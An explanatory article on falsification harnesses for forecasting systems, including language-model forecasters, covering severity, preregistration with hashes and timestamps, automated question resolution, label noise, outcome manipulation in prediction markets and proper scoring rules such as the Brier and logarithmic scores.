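# Falsification harnesses: testing forecasting and reasoning systems against outcomes they have not seen

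## What is a falsification harness, and what does it test?

A falsification harness is a procedure for testing a claim about a forecasting or reasoning system in a way that could show the claim to be false. The system gives its final predictions without access to the outcomes. The tester then scores the predictions against the outcomes and uses a rule fixed beforehand to decide whether the claim has failed. The system can be a statistical model, a panel of people or a large language model with a search engine, as long as it answers questions about the world with stated predictions, usually probabilities.

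Interest in such procedures has grown because language models now forecast, and some research groups have reported that the models match or outperform human forecasters. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined how these groups had tested their systems. They found several ways for information about the outcomes to reach the models, and doubted that a high score on the available question sets would carry over to real-world forecasting. They argued that the scores are hard to trust because a model could have earned them through shortcuts, but they did not claim to have shown that the models forecast badly.

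### The parts, and an example with 100 questions

A harness has seven parts. The table lists them with an invented example, in which a developer claims that a system forecasts better than the base rate (the share of similar past cases in which the event happened).

| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement about the system that could turn out false | The system forecasts better than the base rate |
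| Frozen system | One version, with the same model, instructions and tools from the first prediction to the last | The version that the developer submits on the first day |
| Questions | The items on which the system must commit itself | 100 yes/no questions, such as whether a named bill will pass by a named date |
| Hidden outcomes | Results that the system could not have used when it predicted | A yes or a no for each question |
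| Score | A number for the distance between predictions and outcomes | The average Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome coded 0 or 1 (lower is better) |
| Reference forecast | A simple or public forecast that the system has to beat | 30% on every question, because 30% of similar events happened in the past |
| Pass rule | The threshold and comparison that decide the matter | The system's average must be lower than the reference's by at least 0.02 |

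Suppose 30 of the 100 events happen. The reference forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on each of those 30 questions and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 on each of the other 70, an average of 0.21. This matches the expected score for a correct base rate b, which Paleka and colleagues give as b(1 − b). The system must average 0.19 or less to pass.

Now suppose the system gave 80% to 30 of the questions and 10% to the other 70. If 15 events in each group happen, the squared errors add up to 15 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.64 + 15 × 0.81 + 55 × 0.01 = 22.9, or 0.229 per question. That is worse than the reference, a constant 30%, so the claim is refuted. The system did separate more likely events from less likely ones, since half of the first group happened against about a fifth of the second. But it gave the first group 80% when 50% would have been right.

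If 21 of the favourites happen and only 9 of the others, the same arithmetic gives 0.145, which beats the reference by 0.065. The claim passes the test, though this doesn't prove it.

With 17 favourites and 13 others, the system scores 0.201, which is slightly better than the reference but short of the required margin, so the claim fails under the rule. A developer without a written rule could report the same score as a success, and would probably be tempted to.

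### Other uses of the name

The term "falsification harness" has no agreed definition, and both words have other meanings. In machine learning, a "harness" is usually the software that runs a model through a set of tasks and computes a score. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of such software, found that only 22.8% of harnesses support any estimate of uncertainty, so most users cannot tell whether a gap between two scores reflects a real difference in capability. In control engineering, "falsification" is a search for an input that makes a machine violate its specification, as in *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020). The engineer can choose the most damaging input, whereas someone testing a forecaster can choose the questions but not the outcomes.

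A few projects use the full phrase or something close to it. Sharma calls *falsify-eval* (2026), a software package for testing search and ranking systems, a "calibrated falsification harness". Its documentation gives the example of a student, Mira, who notices that "C" is the most common right answer in past French exams, writes C every time, and scores 80% without knowing any French. A search engine that always returns the most popular document can score well in the same way. The package therefore compares a system's score with four baselines that don't use the query. One of them, which Sharma presents as new, draws the "correct" answers at random but with the frequencies they have in the real data, and it is the one that detects Mira's strategy. To pass, the system must beat all four by a margin. According to the documentation, passing is necessary but not sufficient for credible reporting.

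*Strategy Lab #3 — The Signals That Don't Work*, from the newsletter algorithmictoken, uses the name "The Falsification Harness" for a screen that requires trading signals to succeed on several stretches of data not used to fit them. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) uses "falsification framework" for a statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts what its makers intended rather than something impermissible such as race. An unrelated tool, *falsify*, locks the details of a test before it runs. None of these sources defines the term for forecasting in general, but all three projects set a standard that the system can fail to meet.

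### Refutation and severity

The idea behind that bar comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In his lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), Popper recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that this ease was a defect. Adler's theory could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one, so no behaviour could count against it. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly displaced. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and finding no displacement would have refuted the theory.

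Popper concluded that every genuine test is an attempt to refute, and that a confirmation counts only when the prediction was risky. He also complained of soothsayers whose predictions were so vague that they could hardly be wrong. Much ordinary forecasting has this fault. For example, "tensions may rise" is compatible with any outcome. Stating a probability removes the vagueness, but no single event can contradict a forecast of 80%. A harness therefore needs a pass rule that defines which results count as failure, which in the example is any average above 0.19.

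As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, scientists may respond to a failed prediction by keeping the theory and changing an auxiliary hypothesis instead. Popper allowed that scientists can always rescue a theory this way, though doing so weakens its scientific standing. Similarly, the developer of a forecasting system that fails can say that the questions were ambiguous, the search tool was down, or the quarter was unusual, and some of these excuses will be true. Fixing the parts of a harness in advance leaves fewer excuses, because the developer has already accepted the questions and the score as fair.

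The possibility of refutation is still a low bar, because a test may be able to refute a claim and almost never do so. The philosopher Deborah Mayo addresses this problem in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). She takes the word "severity" from Popper, who in her view never adequately defined it, and starts from a minimal requirement that data agreeing with a claim are no evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement. In a seminar, Mayo (2024) put the idea positively, saying that we have evidence for a claim C to the extent that it has passed a test that "would probably have found C flawed, just if it is".

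One of her illustrations is the statistician Ronald Fisher's experiment with a woman who said she could taste whether the milk had gone into her tea first. Suppose she tastes 16 cups and gets 9 right. That agrees with her having some ability. But a person who merely guesses gets 9 or more right with probability 0.4, so a false claim would have passed nearly as easily as a true one. (In fact she got every cup right.)

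The test in the 100-question example also stops being severe if the tester changes the reference forecast to 50% on every question. That reference always scores 0.25, so the system that failed with a score of 0.229 now passes by 0.021. A forecaster that uses only the base rate scores 0.21 and passes by 0.04. Passing against the 50% reference therefore doesn't support the claim that the system has information beyond the base rate, however many questions the tester asks.

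Mayo describes a case in which such a test did harm. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins at Duke University built a model to predict which chemotherapy would help which patient, and more than 100 people signed up for trials based on it. A student objected that the team had developed the model using only the samples that fitted best, after removing over half of the originals. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the training and test data apart, the model predicted no better than chance.

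The words "just if" in Mayo's formula also rule out a test that no forecaster could pass. Had the 100 questions concerned events with a base rate of 1%, the reference would have scored about 0.0099. Even a perfect forecaster could not have beaten that by 0.02, so failing the test would not be evidence of a lack of skill. It therefore helps to see a test both pass and fail something. In *What survives honest evaluation*, Gençay (2026) applied a set of checks to trading strategies devised by two language models. All of the strategies failed, while plain passive investments passed the same checks.

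A severe test can also refute a claim that had looked secure. In *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), a small language model proposes plans and a separate layer decides which to release. The main experiment produced no false releases. The experimenters then gave the same sealed system 252 new tasks. It released 146 plans, and the single false one triggered a "kill rule" that the experimenters had registered beforehand. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of memory in software agents, likewise lists "frozen falsifiers" with their thresholds, including some that the benchmark's own system failed.

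Severity is relative to a particular way of being wrong. In the original example, the system needs at least 18 hits among its 30 favourites to pass. Random choice would average 9 hits and has roughly a 1 in 28,000 chance of reaching 18, so the test is very severe against it. The test has no severity against a system that has read the answers, since that system always passes. Philosophers also dispute whether severity can be measured satisfactorily with a number. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that Mayo's formal measure does not converge as data accumulate unless its threshold changes with the sample size. The minimal requirement does not depend on that measure, and it is enough to reject the 50% reference.

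### Leaderboards, live tests and backtests

A leaderboard also scores predictions against outcomes, but it produces a ranking, so some system always comes first. If three systems score 0.229, 0.240 and 0.260 on the 100 questions, the top one still did worse than a constant forecast of 30% would have. The ranking tests no stated claim. Paleka and colleagues accept that public benchmarks mainly serve to rank models for users, and add that absolute scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the questions. The same data could be used in a harness if someone said beforehand which system would beat which reference, and by how much.

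In a live test, the tester records predictions before the events happen. Paleka and colleagues regard this as the gold standard, but the answers can take months to arrive. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, also points out that nobody can rerun last quarter with the old prompt for comparison.

A backtest uses events that have already happened. The tester gives the system only what people knew up to an earlier day, called the as-of date. The tester can score the system immediately, but the test assumes that no information about the outcomes reaches it. Any that does is called leakage.

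### The score and the ability

A harness, whether live or replayed, scores a system on particular questions, but people usually care about its ability on other, later questions. Coston describes the general form of this problem. Officials at the UK Department of Work and Pensions wanted an algorithm to find fraudulent welfare claims. Fraud depends on intent and is hard to establish, so they used inaccuracies in claims as a proxy, which also included honest mistakes. An algorithm can do well on such a proxy and badly on the real target, and evaluating it against the proxy will not reveal this. A forecasting score is also a proxy, and it can fail to reflect ability in several ways.

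Many test questions come from platforms where people have already posted probabilities, and Paleka and colleagues warn that a model can match the human crowd by looking these up, without forecasting anything. In the extreme case, the outcome itself leaks to the model.

The developer may try many versions and report the best, even without intending to deceive anyone. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that, because another run of an AI agent costs so little, this search can become routine and largely invisible. Mayo describes an older parallel, an investment firm that assembles many portfolios at random and sends its clients only the one that did best.

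The question writer also affects what a harness tests. Ezra Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench, a public benchmark of AI forecasters. They published a breakdown of 6,402 of its questions, and 3,220 of them came from a single database of armed conflicts. Paleka and colleagues, who reproduce that breakdown, found that questions from such databases follow only a few set templates. A good average score on these 6,402 questions is better evidence that a system can extrapolate conflict counts than that it can forecast elections or medicine.

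Luck also affects scores, and it averages out more slowly than the number of questions suggests because one event can settle many of them. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that must forecast the politics and economics of 2025 from September 2024, before the American presidential election. An honest forecaster spreads its probabilities over both possible winners. But if both candidates are equally likely to win, a reckless forecaster that treats one winner as certain and answers every question accordingly has an even chance of an excellent score on the whole set.

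## How are the claim, the questions and the outcomes settled so that nobody can move them?

A developer who already knows the outcomes can often turn a failed test into a pass by deciding what to count. In the 100-question example, the system that scored 0.229 had given 10% to 70 events, and 15 of them happened. Suppose the developer now declares 12 of those 15 questions badly worded and removes them. The system averages 0.150 on the remaining 88 questions and the constant forecast of 30% averages 0.172, so the system passes by 0.022. Some of the 12 questions may have been badly worded. But the developer looked for faults only in questions the system had forecast badly, so a reader cannot tell what the same search would have found in the questions it forecast well.

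### What to fix before the first outcome

The usual remedy is preregistration. The tester writes down the whole test and deposits it somewhere before anyone knows an outcome. Each entry in the plan settles a choice that someone could otherwise make later.

| What the tester fixes | The later choice that this blocks |
|---|---|
| System version, with its instructions, tools and settings | Running several versions and reporting the best |
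| Question set | Removing questions that the system got wrong, or adding easy ones |
| Treatment of skipped questions | Leaving out hard questions as refusals or technical faults |
| Score | Computing several scores and reporting the most flattering |
| Reference forecast | Swapping the base rate for a weaker rival, such as 50% on everything |
| Pass rule | Calling a margin of 0.009 a success when the plan required 0.02 |
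| Stopping date | Ending the test in a week when the system happens to be ahead |

A skip should count only if the system declares it before the outcome is known. The tester can then enter the reference forecast in place of the missing one, so a system that skips every question will tie with the reference and fall short of the margin.

A provider can change a language model without changing its name, so the plan should give the exact version and the settings that affect the model's answers. Published results seldom include these details. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected public scores for 5,816 AI models and found that 93.9% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary from run to run. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and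 benchmark, the developers had reported none of the basic settings and the outside parties had reported 16.6% of them.

### Hashes and timestamps

A written plan is little help if its author can quietly edit it, or write it after the test and put an earlier date on it. falsify, the tool that locks the details of a test, deals with both problems by means of an open file format called PRML. The procedure has five steps:

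1. The tester fills in a short text file. Its fields include the metric, the threshold, the direction of the comparison, the random seed and a fingerprint of the dataset.
2. The software rewrites the file in one standard form, so that a stray space or a different order of fields does not matter.
3. It computes a cryptographic hash of the result, using a public algorithm called SHA-256. The hash is a string of 64 characters. The same file gives the same hash on any machine, the slightest change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.
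4. The tester sends the hash to a timestamp authority, an independent service that adds the current time and signs the two together. The authority never needs to see the file. The tester can also enter the hash in a public log to which people can add but from which they cannot delete.
5. After the test, anyone who has the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the signed one.

In the tool's example, the threshold is an accuracy of 0.85 and the model reaches 0.934, so the software prints PASS. If someone then lowers the threshold in the file to 0.80, the hashes no longer match and the software prints TAMPERED, even though 0.934 passes both thresholds.

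A forecasting harness must also prevent changes to the predictions. The tester can publish only their hash before the events and reveal the predictions afterward. If the file contains only a whole-number percentage, it has just 101 possible versions, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this.

The timestamp proves that the file existed by a certain moment, but not that the test took place later. A developer could run a benchmark in private, see a score of 0.934, and lock a threshold of 0.85 the next morning. This is much harder in a live test, because a prediction timestamped in March cannot depend on an election result from November. In a backtest the developer can already look up the outcomes, so the lock is much weaker evidence.

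The tool also doesn't verify the result, because whoever ran the test types in the 0.934. Publishing the predictions and outcomes would let others recompute the score. Locking a bar doesn't make it sensible either, since a tester can lock the overly easy 50% reference. A developer could also lock three plans with different margins and later reveal only the strictest one that the system passed. A reader can rule this out only if the tester has to register every plan in one place and open all of them at the end.

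The project behind falsify applied the procedure to SynthID-Text, a watermark that lets software recognise text written by a language model. It set six pass thresholds for the watermark's robustness, then hashed and timestamped them on 11 October 2026. The watermark met the thresholds in 8 of 12 outcomes. Because of the hash and timestamp, readers know that nobody lowered the thresholds after that date to turn the four misses into passes. They still have to take the project's word that it locked the thresholds before the main run, and judge whether the thresholds were demanding. The project published every output, so readers can recompute the scores.

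A harness can handle changes to its plan by giving each new version its own timestamp and leaving the old ones public. An amendment made after the first outcomes arrive should not count towards the verdict. The format's author amended a plan openly in a funding application on Manifund, a site where donors support individual projects. He had set a public test under which the project would go into maintenance mode if it failed to win a certain kind of adoption by 1 December 2026. He later made the test easier by moving the date to 1 February 2027 and adding new ways to pass, such as a single paid engagement. He announced the change on the page, with the old terms beside the new, and said that the project's internal records already contained it.

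The application also reports an assurance firm's objection that its assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. That seems right where two parties sign the plan and each keeps a copy. The hash is more useful to outsiders, who otherwise have only the developer's account of what the plan was.

### The empty field in 635 benchmarks

It is hard to establish how common preregistration is in AI evaluation. Both the tool's documentation and the Manifund application cite a survey of 635 benchmarks in which none had the preregistration field filled in. The figure comes from Reuel and colleagues, who do report that the field for a preregistration link was 0.0% full.

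The zero is weaker evidence than it sounds. Reuel and colleagues' platform fills its fields automatically from existing collections of benchmark descriptions and test results, whose formats have no entry for preregistration. It does not ask benchmark authors whether they preregistered. The only other field at 0.0% records whether a benchmark is still maintained, which the platform leaves to voluntary disclosure. Reuel and colleagues also explain that they left decisions made before a run, such as commitments to a protocol, to separate preregistration systems. So the field would probably have been empty even if many of the 635 benchmarks had been preregistered. The figure does show that readers of the public record have no standard place to look for a preregistration.

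A small count by the format's author gives more direct evidence. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government programme, asks participants in writing to publish the thresholds they use to interpret their results. He read all 29 published case studies and could recover the rule for telling good results from bad in three of them. Only one stated an explicit number. He has an interest in the answer, but he published his reading of each document so that others can dispute it. Even this count covers only what participants disclosed, and some of those behind the other 26 case studies may have had a rule they did not publish.

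### Questions that resolve cleanly

A question needs to be precise before it is locked. "Will 2025 be a bad year for Atlantic hurricanes?" lets the tester decide afterwards what "bad" means. A better version is "Will the US National Hurricane Center's summary page for the 2025 season list at least 15 named storms at 23:59 UTC on 30 November?" This names one source, a number and a deadline with a time zone, so two people who disagree about hurricanes should still agree on the answer.

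The question comes from a set that Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues produced at the forecasting company FutureSearch for *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). Other questions in the set still had flaws. One asked whether the US government would experience a shutdown of at least five consecutive days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A shutdown had already begun on 1 October, and the wording left unclear whether it counted or a new one had to begin. If it counted, the answer was settled by 20 October, a day before the company's agents began researching their forecasts. A question writer can avoid this by saying how to treat events already under way and by closing the question to forecasts before its window opens.

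The named source can also fail. The same shutdown stopped the collection of some government data, which left one of the company's questions without an answer. For each question, the tester should therefore name a second source or state that the question will be annulled, meaning dropped from every forecaster's score, if the first source fails. The tester has to set this rule in advance, because annulling questions one by one afterwards would repeat the trick with the 12 questions.

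It is also hard to confirm that an obscure event did not happen. If the United States had attacked Greenland, everyone would know, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it did not. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that the Treasury did not add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list under two particular orders. Someone has to search the list, so the question should point to a record that a resolver can check to confirm that the event did not happen.

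### Automated writing and resolution

Writing such questions by hand is slow, and a harness may need hundreds. Bosse and colleagues therefore had web-searching language-model agents write them. An agent proposed one to seven rough questions from each of 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and a second agent added precise criteria. This produced 14,073 candidate questions.

Further agents then rated each candidate. A question was kept only if it got the top mark for quality and for lack of ambiguity, and a "very certainly yes" for whether another agent would be able to resolve it. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine. The approach relies on the idea that recognising a good question is easier than writing one, so the company could discard most of the candidates.

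In January 2026, after all the questions had closed, three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided those. In total, 436 questions resolved yes, 1,058 resolved no, and 5 were annulled. The Claude agent made all five annulments. The Gemini agents would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the source was admissible.

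An expert forecaster then carefully resolved a random 100 of the questions, and found four errors:

| Error in the automated resolution | Number in 100 |
|---|---|
| Recorded yes, should have been no | 1 |
| Recorded no, should have been yes | 1 |
| Recorded yes or no, should have been annulled | 2 |

The expert annulled three questions in all, one of which the agents had caught. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9% (4/102) and an error rate of 4.9% (5/102). These are slightly above the raw rates because the estimates start from a uniform prior, which works like adding one imaginary case of each kind.

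They compare the 3.9% favourably with Metaculus, a forecasting platform with human question writers, which annuls about 8% of its questions. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* attributes those annulments to ambiguity and other issues. But the sample had only three annulments in 100, and the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates may not differ. When outside forecasters judged the wording of 149 of the company's questions, they rejected 12, or 8.1%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. An ambiguous question can still resolve without trouble if events avoid the unclear part, which may explain the higher rate. The experiment makes it plausible that agents can write questions about as cleanly as a good platform does, but it also shows that they are poor at noticing when a question has no valid answer.

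### What wrong resolutions do to a score

Wrongly recorded outcomes, which statisticians call label noise, affect even a perfect forecaster. Suppose the resolver records 4% of yes outcomes as no and 4% of no outcomes as yes. If an event has a true probability of 99%, the resolver will record a yes with probability 0.99 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 0.04 ≈ 0.951. The Brier score is calculated from the recorded outcomes, so a forecaster who correctly believes 99% would get the best expected score by reporting about 95%.

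If the true probability is p and the error rate is e, the tester records a yes with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. When e is 4%, this is always between 4% and 96%. A system tuned against such records would learn to keep its forecasts within that range, and would look underconfident to anyone who knew the real outcomes.

Shading the forecast from an honest 99% to 95% improves the expected score only slightly, from 0.0483 to 0.0468. The resolver's errors have a larger effect on the score. The honest forecast would have scored 0.0099 against correct answers, so nearly four-fifths of its measured error comes from the resolver.

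The 4% is an assumption chosen for the arithmetic. Only two of the four errors in FutureSearch's sample swapped a yes and a no. If the rate were 2%, the best report for the same event would be 97%.

Random errors in resolving the questions can also change a verdict. In the 100-question example, a system with 18 hits among its 30 favourites beats the reference by 0.023 (0.187 against 0.210) and passes. If the resolver gets 4% of the answers backwards at random, the system's expected score rises to 0.203 and the reference's to 0.216. The expected margin shrinks to 0.013, so a system that deserved to pass would, on average, fail. Random errors narrow the gap between good and bad forecasters' scores because they hurt confident correct forecasts most.

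Errors that follow a pattern may be worse, because a forecaster can share them. An agent that records "no" because it finds no news of an event will agree with a forecaster that reasons the same way. This may weaken the results of Bosse and colleagues, in which Gemini 3 Pro was both the basis of the resolver and the best forecaster, with a score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. In an extreme case, if 2% of the recorded answers were wrong and Gemini had given each wrong answer 95% while GPT-5 had given it 5%, the errors alone would have put Gemini ahead by 0.018, more than the actual gap. The real effect is probably far smaller, because both models forecast from the same research and would often have made the same errors. A resolver built on a model that is not competing would remove this doubt.

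To find errors in the answers, the tester should recheck a random sample, or have someone recheck all of them without seeing the forecasts. If the tester rechecks only the questions on which the system did badly, the corrections will tend to raise its score. FutureSearch's expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, so a sample of 100 would take about 22 hours at that rate.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

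A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a respected forecaster says a bank is likely to fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A flood forecast can prevent the flood if it leads people to raise the barrier in time.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank charges more interest to borrowers who seem likely to default, and the higher payments make default more likely. Suppose the chance of default is 5% plus half the forecast. If the model forecasts 5%, the default rate will be 7.5%. If the bank then corrects the forecast to 7.5%, the default rate rises to 8.75%, and after more corrections the forecast and the default rate both settle at 10%. Perdomo and colleagues call this forecast performatively stable because it matches the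 default rate it helps produce.

The stable forecast does not always get the best score. In this example, a forecast of 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.09. A forecast of 0% would be wrong, since 5% of borrowers would still default, but its expected score is 0.05, which is better because the forecast makes the outcome more predictable. An honest forecast is guaranteed the best expected score only if forecasting does not affect the event.

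Forecasts have a negligible effect on the outcomes of most test questions. A hurricane forecast, for example, doesn't change the hurricane's path. When a forecast could affect the outcome, the tester can keep the predictions sealed until the questions resolve and publish only a hash in advance, which proves the predictions existed by then. Sealing doesn't work if people already use the system to make decisions. In that case, the claim under test has to be about the forecasts as used, including their effects.

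### People who change the outcome

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, are a common source of questions and reference forecasts. They also give strangers a financial reason to interfere with the result. Someone appears to have done so in April 2026 at Charles de Gaulle Airport, where a sensor supplies the official temperature for Paris. CNN reported the case in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026). On 6 April, the reading jumped to 22°C around 7 p.m., after averaging 18°C that afternoon, and then fell back. A user of Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, won $14,000 by betting on 22°C. On 15 April the sensor reached 22°C again, and a user won $20,000.

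Météo-France, the national weather agency, filed a complaint about tampering with its equipment. *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (Allyn, 2026) reports that police are investigating. Weather enthusiasts speculated about a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody had confirmed a cause when Kennedy and colleagues wrote.

A system that had given 22°C a sensible 3% would have received a Brier score of 0.94 on that question, close to the worst possible. Locking the plan or the predictions would not have helped. The question would have been more robust if it had required a second nearby weather station to agree, or a wait of some days before resolution. Members of a French weather association noticed the first spike the same evening, so even a short delay would have left time to raise the alarm.

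When the outcome depends on a report, people can pressure the reporter. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, wrote that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. Polymarket users had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Common Dreams' *'Bone-Chilling'* (2026) reports that under the market's rules, a missile intercepted by Israel would not count. Those who had bet "no" therefore wanted Fabian to write that the explosion came from a fragment of an interceptor.

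Their first messages were polite, and later ones threatened his life. One person circulated a forged email in which Fabian seemed to promise a correction. Another offered a journalist at a different publication a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the post, according to Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report*. Fabian briefly considered changing it but left it as it was and went to the police, according to NDTV's *Israeli Journalist Gets Death Threats After Reporting Missile Strike* (2026). Polymarket condemned the threats and banned the accounts involved.

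By then people had staked more than $14 million on the question. The market had twice resolved to "yes", but when Protos reported on it, the holders of a cryptocurrency token, who settle the platform's disputes, had yet to make the final decision. A tester who takes questions from such a market also adopts this procedure, unless the plan names another judge. The plan should also say whether the system is predicting the event or the platform's ruling on it, and what happens to a question still in dispute on the stopping date.

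## How is a probability scored against an event that happens only once?

The tester has to compare a probability with a yes or a no, and a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If a forecaster correctly gives each of many bills a 70% chance of passing, about three in ten will still fail, so one failed bill does not refute the forecast.

A claim about the forecaster is easier to refute than a single forecast. If a system gives 70% to each of 100 unrelated events and 70% is right for all of them, the chance that 50 or fewer happen is about 1 in 45,000. A tester who counts 50 can reject the claim that events given 70% happen 70% of the time, without knowing which forecasts were wrong. Counting works only when the system gives every event the same probability. To judge forecasts of 3%, 62% and 88% together, the tester needs a score to average over them, such as the Brier score.

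### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He complained that forecasters could aim for a good score instead of an accurate forecast, since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this.

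His score has this property, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. The forecaster expects a score of (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term is zero if q = p and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 90% gives 0.25 and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

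A score is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea back at least to 1952. Some sensible-looking scores are not proper, such as the linear score, which is the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected linear score of 0.42, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. Lower scores are better, so the linear score rewards exaggeration.

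A proper scoring rule does not make a forecaster's beliefs accurate. Its incentive for honest reporting also depends on the forecaster wanting the best expected score. Someone who only wants to finish first on a leaderboard may do better by gambling on forecasts they don't believe.

Brier's own scores are twice as large as those in the usual modern form because he added the squared error for "no rain" to the squared error for "rain". Ten of his rain forecasts averaged 0.19, and forecasting 30% every time, which was how often it rained, would have scored 0.42. In the modern form, these scores are 0.095 and 0.21. Scores from different papers can be compared directly only if they use the same form.

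### The logarithmic score and confident misses

The other common strictly proper score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, though some writers leave out the minus sign, which makes higher scores better. The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong.

| Probability given to an event that does not happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
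|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score is almost the same for the last three rows, but under the logarithmic score, a single wrong forecast made with complete certainty makes the average infinitely bad, however many good forecasts it includes.

The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score depends on who will use the forecasts. A council might salt the roads whenever the chance of ice exceeds a threshold that depends on the price of salt and the cost of accidents. Gneiting and Raftery describe Mark Schervish's result that a proper score can be written as a weighted sum of the losses of users with different thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The logarithmic score gives a threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so a user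 who acts at 1% counts about 25 times as much as one who acts at 50%. The logarithmic score therefore suits forecasts of bank failures or epidemics, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% can matter a great deal.

The logarithmic score's harsh penalty for confident mistakes is a problem when the recorded answers contain errors. One wrongly recorded answer against a forecast of 99.9% adds 6.91 to the score, about as much as ten forecasts of 50%. Paleka and colleagues consider a case where the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the resolver gets 4% of answers backwards, a forecaster who knows every true probability improves the expected score by never going below 7.4% or above 92.6%. The improvement is small, from 0.540 to 0.537 (lower is better), but it rewards forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. A test plan that uses the logarithmic score should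 at least specify how to handle forecasts of 0% and 100%, for example by moving every forecast into the range from 0.1% to 99.9%.

### Accuracy

Many papers on AI forecasting also report accuracy, which counts a forecast as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. Gneiting and Raftery classify this as proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects to be right 70% of the time whether they report 51%, 70% or 100%, so accuracy penalizes neither honesty nor exaggeration.

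Suppose one system gives 55% to each of 100 events, another gives 99% to each, and 55 of them happen. Both have an accuracy of 55%, but the first has the better Brier score (0.248 versus 0.441, where lower is better) because its probabilities matched how often the events happened. Accuracy is also uninformative about rare events, since a system that always answers "no" will be right 95% of the time when the base rate is 5%.

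### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

A bad Brier score can have several causes. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. The tester groups the questions by the probability the system gave them, and computes three terms:

- **Reliability** is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of events that happened in each group. It measures miscalibration, so despite its name, lower is better.
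- **Resolution** is the average squared gap between the share of events in each group and the share in the whole set. It measures how well the system separates likely events from unlikely ones, and higher is better. It has nothing to do with resolving a question.
- **Uncertainty** is b(1 − b), where b is the share of events in the whole set. The forecaster cannot affect it.

Both averages give more weight to larger groups. The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. The table applies this formula to the 100-question example, in which the system gave a probability of 80% for 30 questions and 10% for the other 70, and 30 of the 100 events happened.

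| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| The system, if 15 favourites and 15 others happen | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.210 | 0.229 |
| The system, if 21 favourites and 9 others happen | 0.004 | 0.069 | 0.210 | 0.145 |

In the middle row, overconfidence cost the system 0.036, more than the 0.017 it earned by telling the events apart.

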